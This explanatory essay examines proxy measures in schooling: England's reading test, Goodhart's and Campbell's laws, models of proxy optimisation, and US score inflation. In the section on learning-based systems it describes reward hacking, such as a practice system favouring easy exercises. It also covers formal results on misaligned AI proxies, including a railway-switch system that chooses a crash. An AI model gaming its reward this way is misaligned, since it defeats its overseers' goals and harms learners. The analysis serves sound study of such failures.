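# Proxy measures and unmeasured values in learning-based educational systems

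## What is a proxy measure, and what does it leave out of schooling?

A proxy measure is something countable that stands in for a goal that is harder to observe. A test score stands in for learning, and a tally of finished online lessons stands in for practice. Schools and governments depend on such measures because they can't observe directly how well a child reads, and because decisions about thousands of pupils need some common basis. But when people work to raise the number itself, it can rise without progress toward the goal, or while things it doesn't measure get worse. Economists and social scientists described this problem in the 1970s. It also matters for the learning-based systems that schools now buy. Older software followed written rules, but engineers fit these systems to data or train them by feedback, using a number that is nearly always a proxy.

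### A reading test and the aim behind it

England's reading test for 11-year-olds is a good first example because its makers have published a list of what it omits. Under the statutory *National curriculum in England*, pupils should read fluently and with understanding, and "develop the habit of reading widely and often, for both pleasure and information". Nearly every pupil in a state-funded school sits the one-hour test at the end of primary school. The Standards and Testing Agency's *English reading test framework* (2015), the specification for the test's writers, allots 50 marks to questions on a booklet of 1,800 to 2,300 words. The 2019 booklet held two stories, of 636 and 904 words, and a 632-word piece about bumblebees. The *2025 KS2 English reading mark schemes* (2025) describe the same format of three texts and 50 marks.

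*Appendix F* (Standards and Testing Agency, 2020), which sets out the case for the 2019 test paper's validity, lists twelve elements of the reading curriculum that the paper leaves out. Seven of them come under the heading of maintaining positive attitudes to reading. The agency considers three of those seven, including recommending books to friends, "too subjective to assess in a pencil and paper test". It judges that the omissions are not significant for the skills of reading comprehension and that teachers can assess the omitted elements in class.

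The agency also tells teachers not to plan lessons from the test specification, and this warning was still on its collection of frameworks in September 2026 (Standards and Testing Agency, 2014). But the 2015 framework gives the first intended use of the results as holding schools accountable for their pupils' attainment and progress, so head teachers have a reason to ignore the warning.

### A test is a sample

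A test's domain is the whole body of knowledge and skill that the test represents. The English framework divides its domain into eight parts, including explaining words in context, retrieving details, making inferences and predicting what might happen next. No single paper covers them evenly. In 2019, 21 of the 50 marks were for retrieval, 17 were for inference and none were for prediction. The agency plans to cover all eight parts over several years.

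A test works much like an opinion poll. Suppose the domain consisted of 1,000 possible questions, and a pupil could answer 700 of them. On a paper of 40 questions drawn at random, she would get about 28 right, or 70 per cent. Chance would shift the result a little (the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40), or about 7 percentage points), but her score would still serve its only purpose, which is to give a fair estimate of how she would do on the 960 questions she never saw.

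Now suppose that her teacher finds out which 40 questions are coming and drills her on the 12 she would have missed. Her score rises to 100 per cent, and she can now answer 712 of the 1,000 questions. She really does know those 40 answers, but they are no longer evidence of how she would do on the other 960. Teachers seldom know the questions in advance, but they do know the format, which is short unseen passages with many retrieval and inference questions. Practice on that format can raise the score by more than it improves reading, a gap that researchers call score inflation.

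The sample has weaknesses even when nobody coaches pupils. Comprehension depends partly on what a reader already knows about the subject, so a child who keeps bees has an advantage with a passage on bumblebees. *How Reading Lists Can Improve Assessments* (Marion, 2026) proposed shared reading lists as a partial remedy, since pupils would come to the test with more knowledge in common. The SERP Institute, an American education research organisation, also points out that finding the main idea of a 250-page novel requires remembering events over many sittings and deciding which of them mattered, while a 250-word passage requires neither.

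### When people work to raise the score

Teachers in New York City have described how a reading test changes lessons. Nicole Radosti Pipia, who teaches in Queens, told Chalkbeat that her fifth- and sixth-graders used to read novels such as *The Giver* but now read none in class (*‘The kids simply cannot handle it’*, 2026). They often read excerpts and short stories instead, to prepare for the kind of questions on standardised exams. *Is learning to read in NYC schools getting in the way* (Gould, 2026) reports a similar change in the Bronx, where Jessica Beck's middle-school classes often read 20 books a year when she began teaching two decades ago. Under the city's new curriculum, she hoped to get through four.

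City officials replied that whole books remain at the core of the programme and that it works, since the share of pupils proficient in reading had risen by 7.2 points in a year, to 56.3 per cent. Three months later, the next results were six points lower. *Sharp drop in NYC schools' reading tests leaves some questioning results* (Gould, 2026) quotes the head of the advocacy group EdTrust-New York, who called for an independent audit of the exam. Children across a whole city are unlikely to have become much better readers and then much worse ones in two years. Some of the change in scores probably came from the exam rather than the classrooms, so the earlier rise was weaker evidence for the programme than it looked in May.

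The case against excerpts is not strong either, at least for comprehension. Timothy Shanahan, a literacy researcher who has worked on textbook programmes for almost 50 years, argued in *Whole Books or Excerpts?* (Shanahan on Literacy, 2025) that no research shows whole books to be better or worse than excerpts for building reading ability, and that American primary schools have always relied on short texts. Schwartz noted in *Novels vs. Excerpts* (2025) that no national dataset tracks how much pupils read in school, so nobody can say how much practice has changed.

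The most encouraging result for teaching novels comes from England, where 20 teachers read two challenging novels with their classes over 12 weeks. *Beyond Excerpts*, an essay by Natalie Wexler in the American Federation of Teachers' magazine, reports that pupils made almost nine months of progress on a standardised comprehension test, and weak readers made 16. But all 20 teachers taught novels, so there were no classes that spent the same weeks on excerpts to compare them with.

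If Shanahan is right that excerpts work as well as whole novels, Pipia's pupils would score no worse than before, but they would still have gone a year without reading a novel together. If that is a loss, their scores would not show it.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

One of the two standard statements of the problem, both from the mid-1970s, comes from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976). Campbell, a psychologist interested in how governments evaluate their own programmes, argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In schools, he argued, achievement tests may be valuable indicators while teachers aim at general competence, but once scores become the goal of teaching,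 they lose that value and distort the teaching too.

The economist Charles Goodhart had made a narrower remark at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had chosen certain measures of the money supply as targets because those measures moved predictably with the rest of the economy. The relationships then broke down, and they broke down worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart concluded, half-jokingly, that any pattern observed in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities. It is stronger than either original, because Goodhart wrote of a tendency and Campbell of a matter of degree, and neither claimed that every target becomes useless.

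Goodhart's law and Campbell's law make different claims, though people often use the names interchangeably. Under Goodhart's law, the measure stops predicting what it used to predict. Campbell's law includes that claim and adds that the activity being measured gets worse. In New York, Goodhart's law bears on whether the 7.2-point rise meant better reading. Campbell's law also bears on whether pupils lost their novels because of the effort to raise scores, which could have happened even if every point of the rise was genuine.

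*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) draws a related practical distinction between choosing a metric closer to the true goal and stopping people from gaming the gap that remains. A reading test with longer passages would help with the first, but it would do little to stop a school from spending the spring on practice papers.

### What schools are for

Calling something a loss assumes a view of what schools should provide. Gert Biesta, a Dutch philosopher of education, offered one in *Good Education in an Age of Measurement* (2010), which distinguishes three purposes of education. Qualification means gaining the knowledge, skills and dispositions to do things, at work and elsewhere. Socialisation means coming to belong to existing communities, with their customs and values. Subjectification means becoming the subject of one's own life, someone who judges and acts for herself rather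 than merely fitting in.

A class that reads a novel together may serve all three purposes. The pupils learn vocabulary and inference, they learn how to disagree courteously about a book, and occasionally one decides that the hero was wrong and that she would have acted differently. The reading test measures much of the qualification and almost none of the rest. Biesta worried that schools measure what they can and then come to value whatever they have measured.

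Many people would reverse these priorities and put academic learning first, because the other goods depend on it and because school is the only place where many children will get it. For example, a child who cannot decode the words on a page will not come to love novels. Although the English curriculum also refers to pleasure, it describes pupils who do not learn to speak, read and write fluently as "effectively disenfranchised".

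The same people often defend published scores as protecting the children schools are most likely to neglect. A school can describe its ethos warmly while its poorest pupils leave unable to read, and without a common test their parents have little evidence to dispute the description. Even when EdTrust-New York did not trust the scores, it asked for an audit of the exam rather than asking the state to drop it.

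This argument is a good one, and it applies to more than test scores. *Reading Full Books in Secondary English Language Arts Classrooms* (Woo, 2026) reported a nationally representative survey for the research organisation RAND, in which American secondary English teachers assigned an average of four full books a year and 9 per cent assigned none. Teachers with more disadvantaged pupils assigned fewer. Nobody would know about that inequality if RAND had not counted the books. But the finding also shows that the protection extends only to what somebody counts. If schools with low scores respond with more excerpts and more drill, the children whom the scores should protect may lose the most of what the tests don't measure. The survey cannot establish whether this explains the pattern.

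### Unmeasured, costly to measure, perhaps unmeasurable

An unmeasured good is something valuable in schooling that the measure in use does not capture, whether or not it could be measured. The agency's list of omissions includes very different kinds of goods. One is learning poetry by heart, which a different test could easily measure, since a teacher can hear a child recite a poem in two minutes.

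Discussion of books is harder to measure, because someone would have to listen to each child and other people would have to agree with the judgement. A year group in England has more than 600,000 pupils, so listening to each for ten minutes would take over 100,000 hours, before any second marker checked the results. Discussion can be measured this way, but governments have not wanted to pay for it, and the agency leaves the judgement to class teachers.

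Enjoyment is partly measurable with simple surveys. According to the figures in AFT's essay, 14 per cent of American 13-year-olds read for fun every day or almost every day in 2023, down from 27 per cent in 2012 and 32 per cent in 1994. These figures are useful, but they record how often children say they read, and they would probably soon become less reliable if schools' ratings depended on them.

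Some goods may be impossible to measure. In *I Don’t Want a Learning Dashboard for My Child*, Thomas (2026), a data scientist, held that the quality of the connection between a child and a teacher cannot be quantified. She asserts this more than she argues for it, and taken literally it seems too strong, because a researcher can ask pupils whether their teacher knows them well and average the replies. There are better reasons to doubt that such goods can be measured. The qualities that make one such relationship good may not be comparable, on any single scale, with those that make another good. Also, a teacher who listens in order to earn a listening score is no longer doing quite what the score was meant to measure. It is still disputed whether these doubts apply to care (roughly, attention to a particular pupil's needs that the pupil recognises as such).

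The practical response depends on why a good goes unmeasured. A good that merely lacks an instrument needs a different instrument, and one that is costly to measure needs money or a small sample of pupils. If a good cannot be measured at all, a school can still protect time for it. Sometimes leaving something out of a test also protects it. The agency excluded the discussion of themes and conventions across a wide range of writing partly because testing it would require teachers to teach particular genres, which could narrow what pupils read.

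### Systems that learn from a number

One New York teacher in Chalkbeat's article must spend half of each 40-minute lesson, four days a week, on an online reading programme. Her pupils often click through it and go to YouTube. A count of completed screens would still record this as practice. The risk is greater with learning-based systems, because the software may learn how to behave from such a count.

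Engineers train these systems mainly with two kinds of numbers, labels and rewards. A training label is the recorded answer attached to an example, such as the mark a teacher gave to an essay. The software adjusts until its predictions come close to the labels on past examples, and engineers hope it will also do well on new ones. A reward is a number that training pushes a system to increase. The system tries something, such as setting a particular exercise, receives a score for the result, and gradually shifts towards whatever scored well, without anyone supplying a right answer. Many products use both.

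| System | What it does | Number it learns from | Goal behind the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive practice | Chooses a pupil's next exercise | Labels for right and wrong answers; sometimes a reward for correct answers, estimated mastery or time spent | Knowledge that lasts |
| AI tutor | Teaches through dialogue, using a language model | Large amounts of text, then a reward such as ratings of its replies or the share of problems a pupil solves | Understanding that the pupil can use alone |
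| Automated marking | Scores essays and short answers | Labels from human markers; success means agreement with them | The quality of the work |
| Risk prediction | Flags pupils who may fail or drop out | Labels from records of who failed or dropped out before | Knowing who needs help |

Software that learns from labels reproduces whatever the labels contain. If markers have favoured long essays, an automated marker trained on their grades will probably favour them too. The problem is less obvious in dropout records, where a pupil whom a teacher talked into staying appears only as someone who stayed. The label therefore records who left despite any help they got, not who needed help.

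A reward can produce more surprises, because the system searches for ways to raise it and the designers may not have foreseen them all. Rewarding correct answers, for example, can favour easy exercises. Computer scientists call it reward hacking when a system raises its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Thomas argues that AI often makes the familiar problems with metrics worse because it is so effective at optimising them. This argument has some merit. A teacher under pressure to raise scores still knows the value of reading a novel and may find an afternoon for one, but a practice system trained only on correct answers has no data that represents that value. However, engineers can change a system's reward, whereas a head teacher cannot change a national test.

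## When does maximising a partial measure do harm?

A head teacher can measure only part of what she values, and a practice system's reward usually covers even less. Maximising the measured part may still leave pupils better off, depending on where the school starts, how far anyone pushes the measure, and whether measured and unmeasured goals compete for the same hours.

### An incomplete goal and limited resources

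*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) mathematically models a person who gives a machine an incomplete goal. The person values many features of the world, and more of each is better, but the goal she writes down, the proxy, includes only some of them. The machine then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy. Every feature has a lowest possible value, and resources are finite, so past some point more of one feature means less of another. In a school, the features might be reading, arithmetic, curiosity and kindness, and the scarce resource is mostly time.

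They proved that if this process settles, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Suppose the process stopped with some curiosity left. Lowering curiosity a little would not reduce the proxy, because curiosity isn't in it, and it would free some time. Spending that time on reading would raise the proxy. So the proxy was not yet at its maximum, and the process would not have stopped there. Curiosity is lost only because it takes up time, and the same argument applies to any other omitted feature that is above its minimum.

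The proof assumes that every feature uses up resources, so cutting any of them frees resources for the others. If curious pupils learn to read faster, cutting curiosity means that reading takes more resources to teach, and the argument fails.

The model has also been applied to an online media company that values advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but puts only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. It eventually falls whichever two features go into the proxy.

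### Skill and care in numbers

Neth (2026) uses this model in *Against Proxy Optimization* to ask when maximising a proxy is harmful. The paper's simplest example has two features, happiness and beauty, but they could equally be tested skill (x) and care (y). True value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and neither feature can fall below 0. The resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Each extra unit of a feature doubles the resources that feature uses, so later units require more than earlier ones.

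A school gets the highest total by splitting its resources equally. Then 2^x = 10, so skill and care are each about 3.32 and the total is about 6.64. A school that maximises skill alone lets care fall to 0. Care still uses 2^0 = 1 of the 20 units, which leaves 19 for skill, so skill and the total are both about 4.25.

A school that starts with 3 each of skill and care, a total of 6, ends up worse off, while one that starts with 2 of each, a total of 4, ends up slightly better off. Neth makes no assumption about the route, but suppose the stronger school first uses its spare resources to improve skill and only then begins to cut care.

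| Stage | Skill (x) | Care (y) | True value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources go to skill | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Care falls to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Care falls to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Care falls to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Skill rises at every stage, so anyone who watches only the scores sees steady improvement. But each unit of care given up adds less skill than the one before, from 0.42 for the first to 0.08 for the last. The weaker school can at first raise skill without giving up any care, which lifts its overall value from 4 to 6. At that point it matches the stronger school (skill 4, care 2), and it then follows the same path down to 4.25, so both schools would have done better to stop early.

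### Worse than what?

Losing all of an omitted feature isn't always bad, since in some cases the best possible state has none of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore added a condition, compactness, to guarantee harm. It requires that, for any given value, the set of feasible states worth at least that much is closed and bounded. Loosely, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than the given value. If this condition holds and an omitted feature can fall low enough, fully optimising the partial measure pushes true value below any chosen level.

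Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the guarantee depends on how low the omitted feature can fall. The skill-and-care example satisfies compactness, yet the weaker school still gains because care cannot fall below 0. If care could fall to −10, which might represent active cruelty, maximising skill would bring the total down to about −5.7.

Compactness is too strong a condition because it rules out any scale of value with a lower limit. Suppose someone converts the total to a scale between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)). The ranking of states stays the same, and maximising skill does the same damage. But every state that the available resources allow is now worth more than 0. The compactness condition leaves out the floors under skill and care, so these states include some with arbitrarily low care. The set is therefore unbounded,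 and the condition fails.

Neth proposes two replacements. The first, Minimal Balance, holds if at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in every feasible state where true value is highest. The example meets this condition, since its best state has 3.32 units of care. When the condition holds, maximising the proxy never reaches the best state, but the condition doesn't settle whether the school would have done better by changing nothing.

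Actual Balance is a test for this harm. It holds if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. A school that provides no care can reach a total of at most 4.25. So Actual Balance holds for the school that starts at 6, which will end up worse off if it keeps maximising skill, but not for the one that starts at 4.

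These conditions should appeal to anyone who doubts that care and test scores belong on one scale. Minimal Balance requires only a judgement about which states are best, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking, which may have gaps. A head teacher has to judge whether her school would be worse than it is now if it had no care at all and the highest scores it could then achieve, but she doesn't have to put a number on care. Most heads would probably say it would be worse, though the answer is less obvious in a school where few pupils learn to read.

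Where numbers are available, Neth defines two losses. Ideal proxy loss is the best possible value minus the value at the proxy's maximum, which in the example is about 2.40 (6.64 − 4.25, before rounding). Actual proxy loss is the present value minus the value at the proxy's maximum. It is 1.75 for the stronger school and −0.25, a small gain, for the weaker one. The ideal loss also limits how much effort is worth making to avoid the proxy. If a school could find out what it really values, for example by visiting lessons and talking to pupils, and pursue that directly, doing so would be worthwhile as long as the effort reduced value by no more than 2.40 on the same scale.

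Putting every valued feature into the proxy doesn't always prevent harm, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In one of their examples, a system controls two railway switches. It values three of the four possible settings correctly but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash, so with enough optimising power it will choose the crash. Their theorems establish that such proxies can exist but don't show that a typical proxy is that bad. Still, a school that adds "pastoral conversations logged" to its dashboard has included care in some sense, and the number could be highest when staff log conversations that hardly took place.

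All these results describe where optimisation ends in the long run but not how fast it gets there, so a school cannot use them to predict whether the harm will arrive in a term or in fifty years. Parents, laws and teachers' consciences may keep a school from ever coming close to that extreme, although Neth thinks it unwise to count on such outside forces. These long-run results may matter more for AI systems, including AI tutors, because developers often train them under heavy optimisation pressure.

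### Paying for part of a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) began *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and skill in speaking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. They showed that both effects follow from one model, in which pay influences how a worker divides her attention as well as how hard she works.

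Suppose a teacher works on basic skills, which a test measures, and on higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. If she does some of each, the best bonus per point of measured skill is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what the school gains from a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly extra effort on each becomes more burdensome for the teacher. C₁₂ describes how effort on one changes the burden of extra effort on the other. It is positive if the tasks are substitutes, competing for her time and energy, and negative if they are complements, so that work on one makes the other easier. The teacher's dislike of risk is r, and the amount of chance in the scores is σ².

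Suppose the test is perfectly reliable, so that σ² is 0 and the formula's denominator is 1, and let B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ all equal 1. If the tasks don't affect each other, the best bonus is 1. If they are substitutes, with C₁₂ = 0.5, it falls to 0.5, and if they are complements, with C₁₂ = −0.5, it rises to 1.5. If the tasks are substitutes and higher-order thinking is worth twice as much as basic skills, so that B₂ = 2, the best bonus is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The school should then pay nothing for test scores, even though the test is perfectly reliable, because any bonus would draw effort away from higher-order thinking, which is more valuable.

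Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered a builder whose client can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail. They proved that if the builder can shift effort freely between the two, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract is a fixed wage, because any bonus for finishing on time would draw all his effort there. The proof assumes that he will do some work without a bonus because he doesn't mind it, which seems reasonable for most teachers too. But effort rarely moves so freely. Few teachers would stop talking to their pupils for a bonus of one pound, so the result is best read as a warning that bonuses can draw effort away from unmeasured work, rather than a prediction of how much effort will move.

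The paper also proposes dividing the work. A school could pay one person partly by results to drill basic skills and another a fixed salary to do everything else. This works only if the tasks can be separated, but a teacher often shows care in the way she corrects a spelling mistake.

Checking whether scores still reflect learning would not reveal a loss of this kind. An Education Next article on Holmstrom's work describes a hypothetical testing programme in which every school spends three weeks on test preparation. Because all the schools do this, differences in scores still closely match differences in achievement, but the schools have wasted three weeks on activities that build few lasting skills.

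### When the measure becomes the value

A bonus can change what a teacher does without changing what she wants, but *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how people's wants can change too. In value capture, a person or group starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. They encounter a simplified version, typically a number, in their surroundings, often an institution. They adopt it unchanged, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

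Nguyen's main example draws on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder into American law schools after a magazine began ranking them. The schools used to have different missions, such as academic research or serving poor local communities. Schools that kept to an unusual mission dropped in the rankings and lost applicants and donations, so most abandoned such missions. Nguyen sees this as a case of perverse incentives, because administrators may have had to follow the rankings whatever their own values.

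The applicants are Nguyen's example of capture. Before the rankings, choosing a school made many applicants think about what kind of lawyer they hoped to be. Once the rankings were available, most seemed simply to want the "best" school, as the list defined it. The evidence about their motives is weaker than the evidence about their behaviour, because employers also look at the rankings, and an applicant who only wanted a good job would act in much the same way. The United Nations' ranking of countries by human development is a clearer case, because governments became deeply invested in their positions although no concrete reward depended on them.

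Capture can also happen to people who would describe their values just as they did before, which Nguyen calls application capture. A head teacher might sincerely say that curiosity matters most to her, yet look only at test scores when deciding whether the school has had a good year. It would not be capture if she used a score target for a year and then asked whether her pupils were reading better and enjoying it more, ready to drop the target if they weren't.

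Nguyen's objection to value capture is that institutions need numbers that mean the same everywhere, while a person needs values that fit her own life. In written comments, a teacher can advise a future nurse and a future journalist differently. A grade average leaves out that advice, but it lets an admissions officer sort thousands of applicants in seconds. A better average would still fit the pupil poorly, because it would have to be uniform to be useful to the institution. Nguyen doesn't think capture is always wrong, however, and accepts that people often welcome the motivation a score provides.

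Neth's simpler explanation is that capture is often bad because captured people maximise a proxy and so run into proxy failure. The two accounts fit together. Neth's more practical remedies, such as stopping when things get worse, depend on someone noticing the decline, and people in a captured school may no longer be looking for it.

### Selection error and gaming

A measure can also mislead a school even when nobody there has changed their effort or values. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four ways in which the link between a measure and a goal breaks down when people try to maximise the measure.

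Regressional Goodhart is the most basic kind. Selecting the highest scores also selects for good luck. Suppose a fifth of the variation in schools' scores is chance, and both merit and luck follow a bell curve. Then schools that score 20 points above average are, on average, only 16 points better than average. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people first observed the pattern. If pupils who do half an hour of homework learn more than pupils who do none, it doesn't follow that four hours would be better still.

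In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who trains general test-taking skills. Scores on two different tests may then agree less than they used to, because she has changed one of the reasons the same pupils did well on both. Adversarial Goodhart is gaming, in which people with goals of their own influence the measure because they know that someone else will use it. Campbell's law falls into this category.

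A ministry that picks the ten highest-scoring schools as models will partly reward luck, even if every head teacher is honest. More years of data would reduce this selection error, but not gaming.

The harm from selection error depends on how large the errors can become. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. A 40-question test can overstate a pupil's knowledge only by a limited amount. A count of completed online lessons has no such limit, since a pupil who leaves a script running overnight could record thousands. A search for the hardest-working pupils might therefore select those who used scripts.

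Harm also depends on how the measure's error relates to the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal's value is low. In that case, stronger selection drives the goal's value towards zero. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises benign Goodhart as the favourable case, in which very large true differences are more common than very large errors and optimising the measure remains useful.

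### When a partial measure helps

The same mathematics also gives reasons to use proxies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as roughly the value gained by spending a little more of the available resources on it. If the proxy contains the features with the highest sensitivity, and the machine doesn't waste resources, small improvements in the proxy also improve true value. In Neth's example, a kind school with poor teaching could be at skill 1 and care 4. Resources spent on skill there produce eight times as much value as resources spent on care. The school gains by concentrating on skill, even if care falls somewhat, until the two are equal. People who defend published scores on behalf of neglected pupils often have a school like this in mind, and the model supports them up to that point.

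A proxy is also safer when the measured and unmeasured goods support each other. Children may work harder for a teacher who knows them, so a school under pressure to raise scores would have reason to protect care. In the multitask model, this mutual support justifies a larger bonus. Whether care and tested skill do support each other is a factual question, and the answer may depend on the period considered. They compete for time within a single lesson, but a teacher who spends September getting to know her class may get better results over the whole year.

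Mild pressure often helps as well. Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit it, such as a quantiliser, which chooses from, say, the best-scoring tenth of options rather than always taking the best one. But mild pressure does not protect against a measure that is already wrong about common behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a numerical example with five possible outputs. One proxy overrated rare, poor outputs, and true reward rose to about 0.67 before further optimisation brought it down to about 0.40. Another proxy had its largest error on an output that was already common, and true reward fell from the start. A reward for completed screens would resemble the second proxy in a class where many pupils already click through without reading.

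## What happened when schools were judged by test scores?

The United States has an unusually long record of judging schools by test scores. By the end of the 1970s, at least 29 states had minimum competency tests, which pupils typically had to pass to graduate from high school. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required states to test pupils in reading and maths every year from grade 3 to grade 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14), and schools across the country faced penalties if too few pupils passed. Its successor, the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, kept the tests but returned most decisions about penalties to the states.

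In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, Ho and Polikoff (2025) list the main side effects in schools as score inflation, a narrower curriculum, cheating, and triage (concentrating help on the pupils whose results will count most). They also point out that a low score doesn't show whether a school isn't trying or lacks the means to do better. The state and the school can therefore each use the score to demand more from the other, but the state has more power to insist.

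### How an audit test works

An audit test is a second test of the same subject with no stakes attached. The pupil in the earlier example raised her score from 70 to 100 per cent after her teacher drilled her on the 12 questions she would have missed. On an audit test made from a fresh random draw of 40 questions from the same 1,000, she would get about 71 per cent. Her official score rose by 30 points and her expected audit score by about one, so about 29 points of the official gain are inflation. Chance affects one pupil's audit result but matters much less in an average over thousands of pupils.

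In real audits, the two tests usually come from different organisations and differ in content and format. The gap between the two gains is a good estimate of inflation only if both tests cover much the same domain, similar pupils sit both, and pupils' effort on the audit test stays about the same from year to year. If pupils try equally little in both years, their scores will be too low in both, but the change between them will still be about right.

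Most American studies use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that began in 1969. It typically samples about 1,750 pupils in 100 schools for each state, subject and grade, and each pupil answers only some of the questions. Neither pupils nor individual schools receive results, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it.

Researchers usually express gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread, so they can compare tests with different scales. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 54th percentile of the original distribution. In an experiment in Tennessee, small classes raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

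### A district that changed its test

The simplest audit is to give an old test again after schools have stopped preparing for it. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, did this in a large, poor urban district that took part on condition of anonymity. Its third-graders took a commercial multiple-choice test (labeled Test C in the study) until 1986, when the district switched to a similar one (Test B). In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

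The scores below are grade equivalents for maths in the median school. A score of 3.7 was the national median for third-graders tested in spring, and each 0.1 is about a month of schooling.

| Test | 1986 | 1987 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test C | 4.25 (official test) | Not given | 3.83 (audit test) |
| Test B | Not given | 3.7 (official test) | 4.3 (official test) |

Official maths scores fell in 1987 and then recovered completely, but on Test C the pupils of 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. After the researchers adjusted Test C to more recent national norms, the 1990 pupils scored about six months lower on it than on Test B. One school scored more than three years lower. The most likely explanation is that teachers had prepared pupils for whichever test was in use, in which case the 1986 scores were probably inflated too.

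About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990, so the same children's scores can be compared. In maths, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile on Test B but only the 51st on Test C. The gap in reading was much smaller, with the median pupil at the 42nd percentile on Test B and the 38th on Test C. That makes sense, because reading scores on Test B had risen by only a month since 1987, leaving little gain to inflate.

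The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content as Test B but used open-ended questions and questions with several right answers. They first tried it in two other districts so that they could adjust for its greater difficulty. After that adjustment, pupils still scored seven months lower in maths and three months lower in reading than on Test B. Some of them could apparently do the maths only when the questions came in the form they had practised.

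### Kentucky and Texas

Many reformers hoped that better tests would solve the problem. In the 1990s Kentucky rewarded or penalised schools mainly for changes in their scores on KIRIS, a new assessment based on the state's own standards, with tasks that went beyond multiple choice. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) examined whether the large gains that followed were real. Fourth-grade KIRIS reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while the state's NAEP reading scores hardly moved. In maths, KIRIS scores rose roughly four times as fast as NAEP scores.

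In an earlier survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Kentucky's teachers attributed their schools' first score gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

In Texas, people called the gains on the state's test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), a miracle. Pupils had to pass the test to graduate, and its results affected teachers' and principals' appraisals and sometimes their pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the TAAS with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the TAAS but only 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more on the TAAS,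 up to 0.49, but pupils of colour as a group gained only 0.15 on NAEP.

The gap between black and white pupils narrowed a great deal on the TAAS but widened slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 the TAAS gap was about half the size of the NAEP gap. Part of the narrowing may have come from the TAAS being easy, since pupils who already had nearly full marks could not improve much. But an easy test would also have held down the overall gains, so this cannot explain why TAAS scores rose faster than NAEP scores.

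Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of the three tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But a school's average in TAAS maths had almost no relation to its average on the other maths test (a correlation of 0.02). Among individual pupils the correlation was 0.46, so the TAAS did distinguish stronger pupils from weaker ones. A possible explanation is that schools differed a lot in how intensively they prepared for the TAAS, which would distort comparisons between schools more than comparisons between pupils. Klein and colleagues were rightly reluctant to draw conclusions from 20 schools in one part of the state.

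Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable score inflation beyond Kentucky and Texas, in several states with quite different testing systems. Across four states in the 1990s, scores on the state's test rose by an average of 0.08 standard deviations more than NAEP scores over two years. This gap is far smaller than Kentucky's and close to that of white fourth-graders in Texas, whose excess gain in reading was 0.18 over four years, or 0.09 per two years.

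### Predictable questions

Texas published its questions after each test, and the new ones it wrote for the following year used similar wording, graphics and types of problem. If a test always asks for the area of a rectangle with two sides labelled, pupils can learn to multiply the two numbers without understanding area. They will get that question right every year, but fail when another test asks for the area of an L-shaped room.

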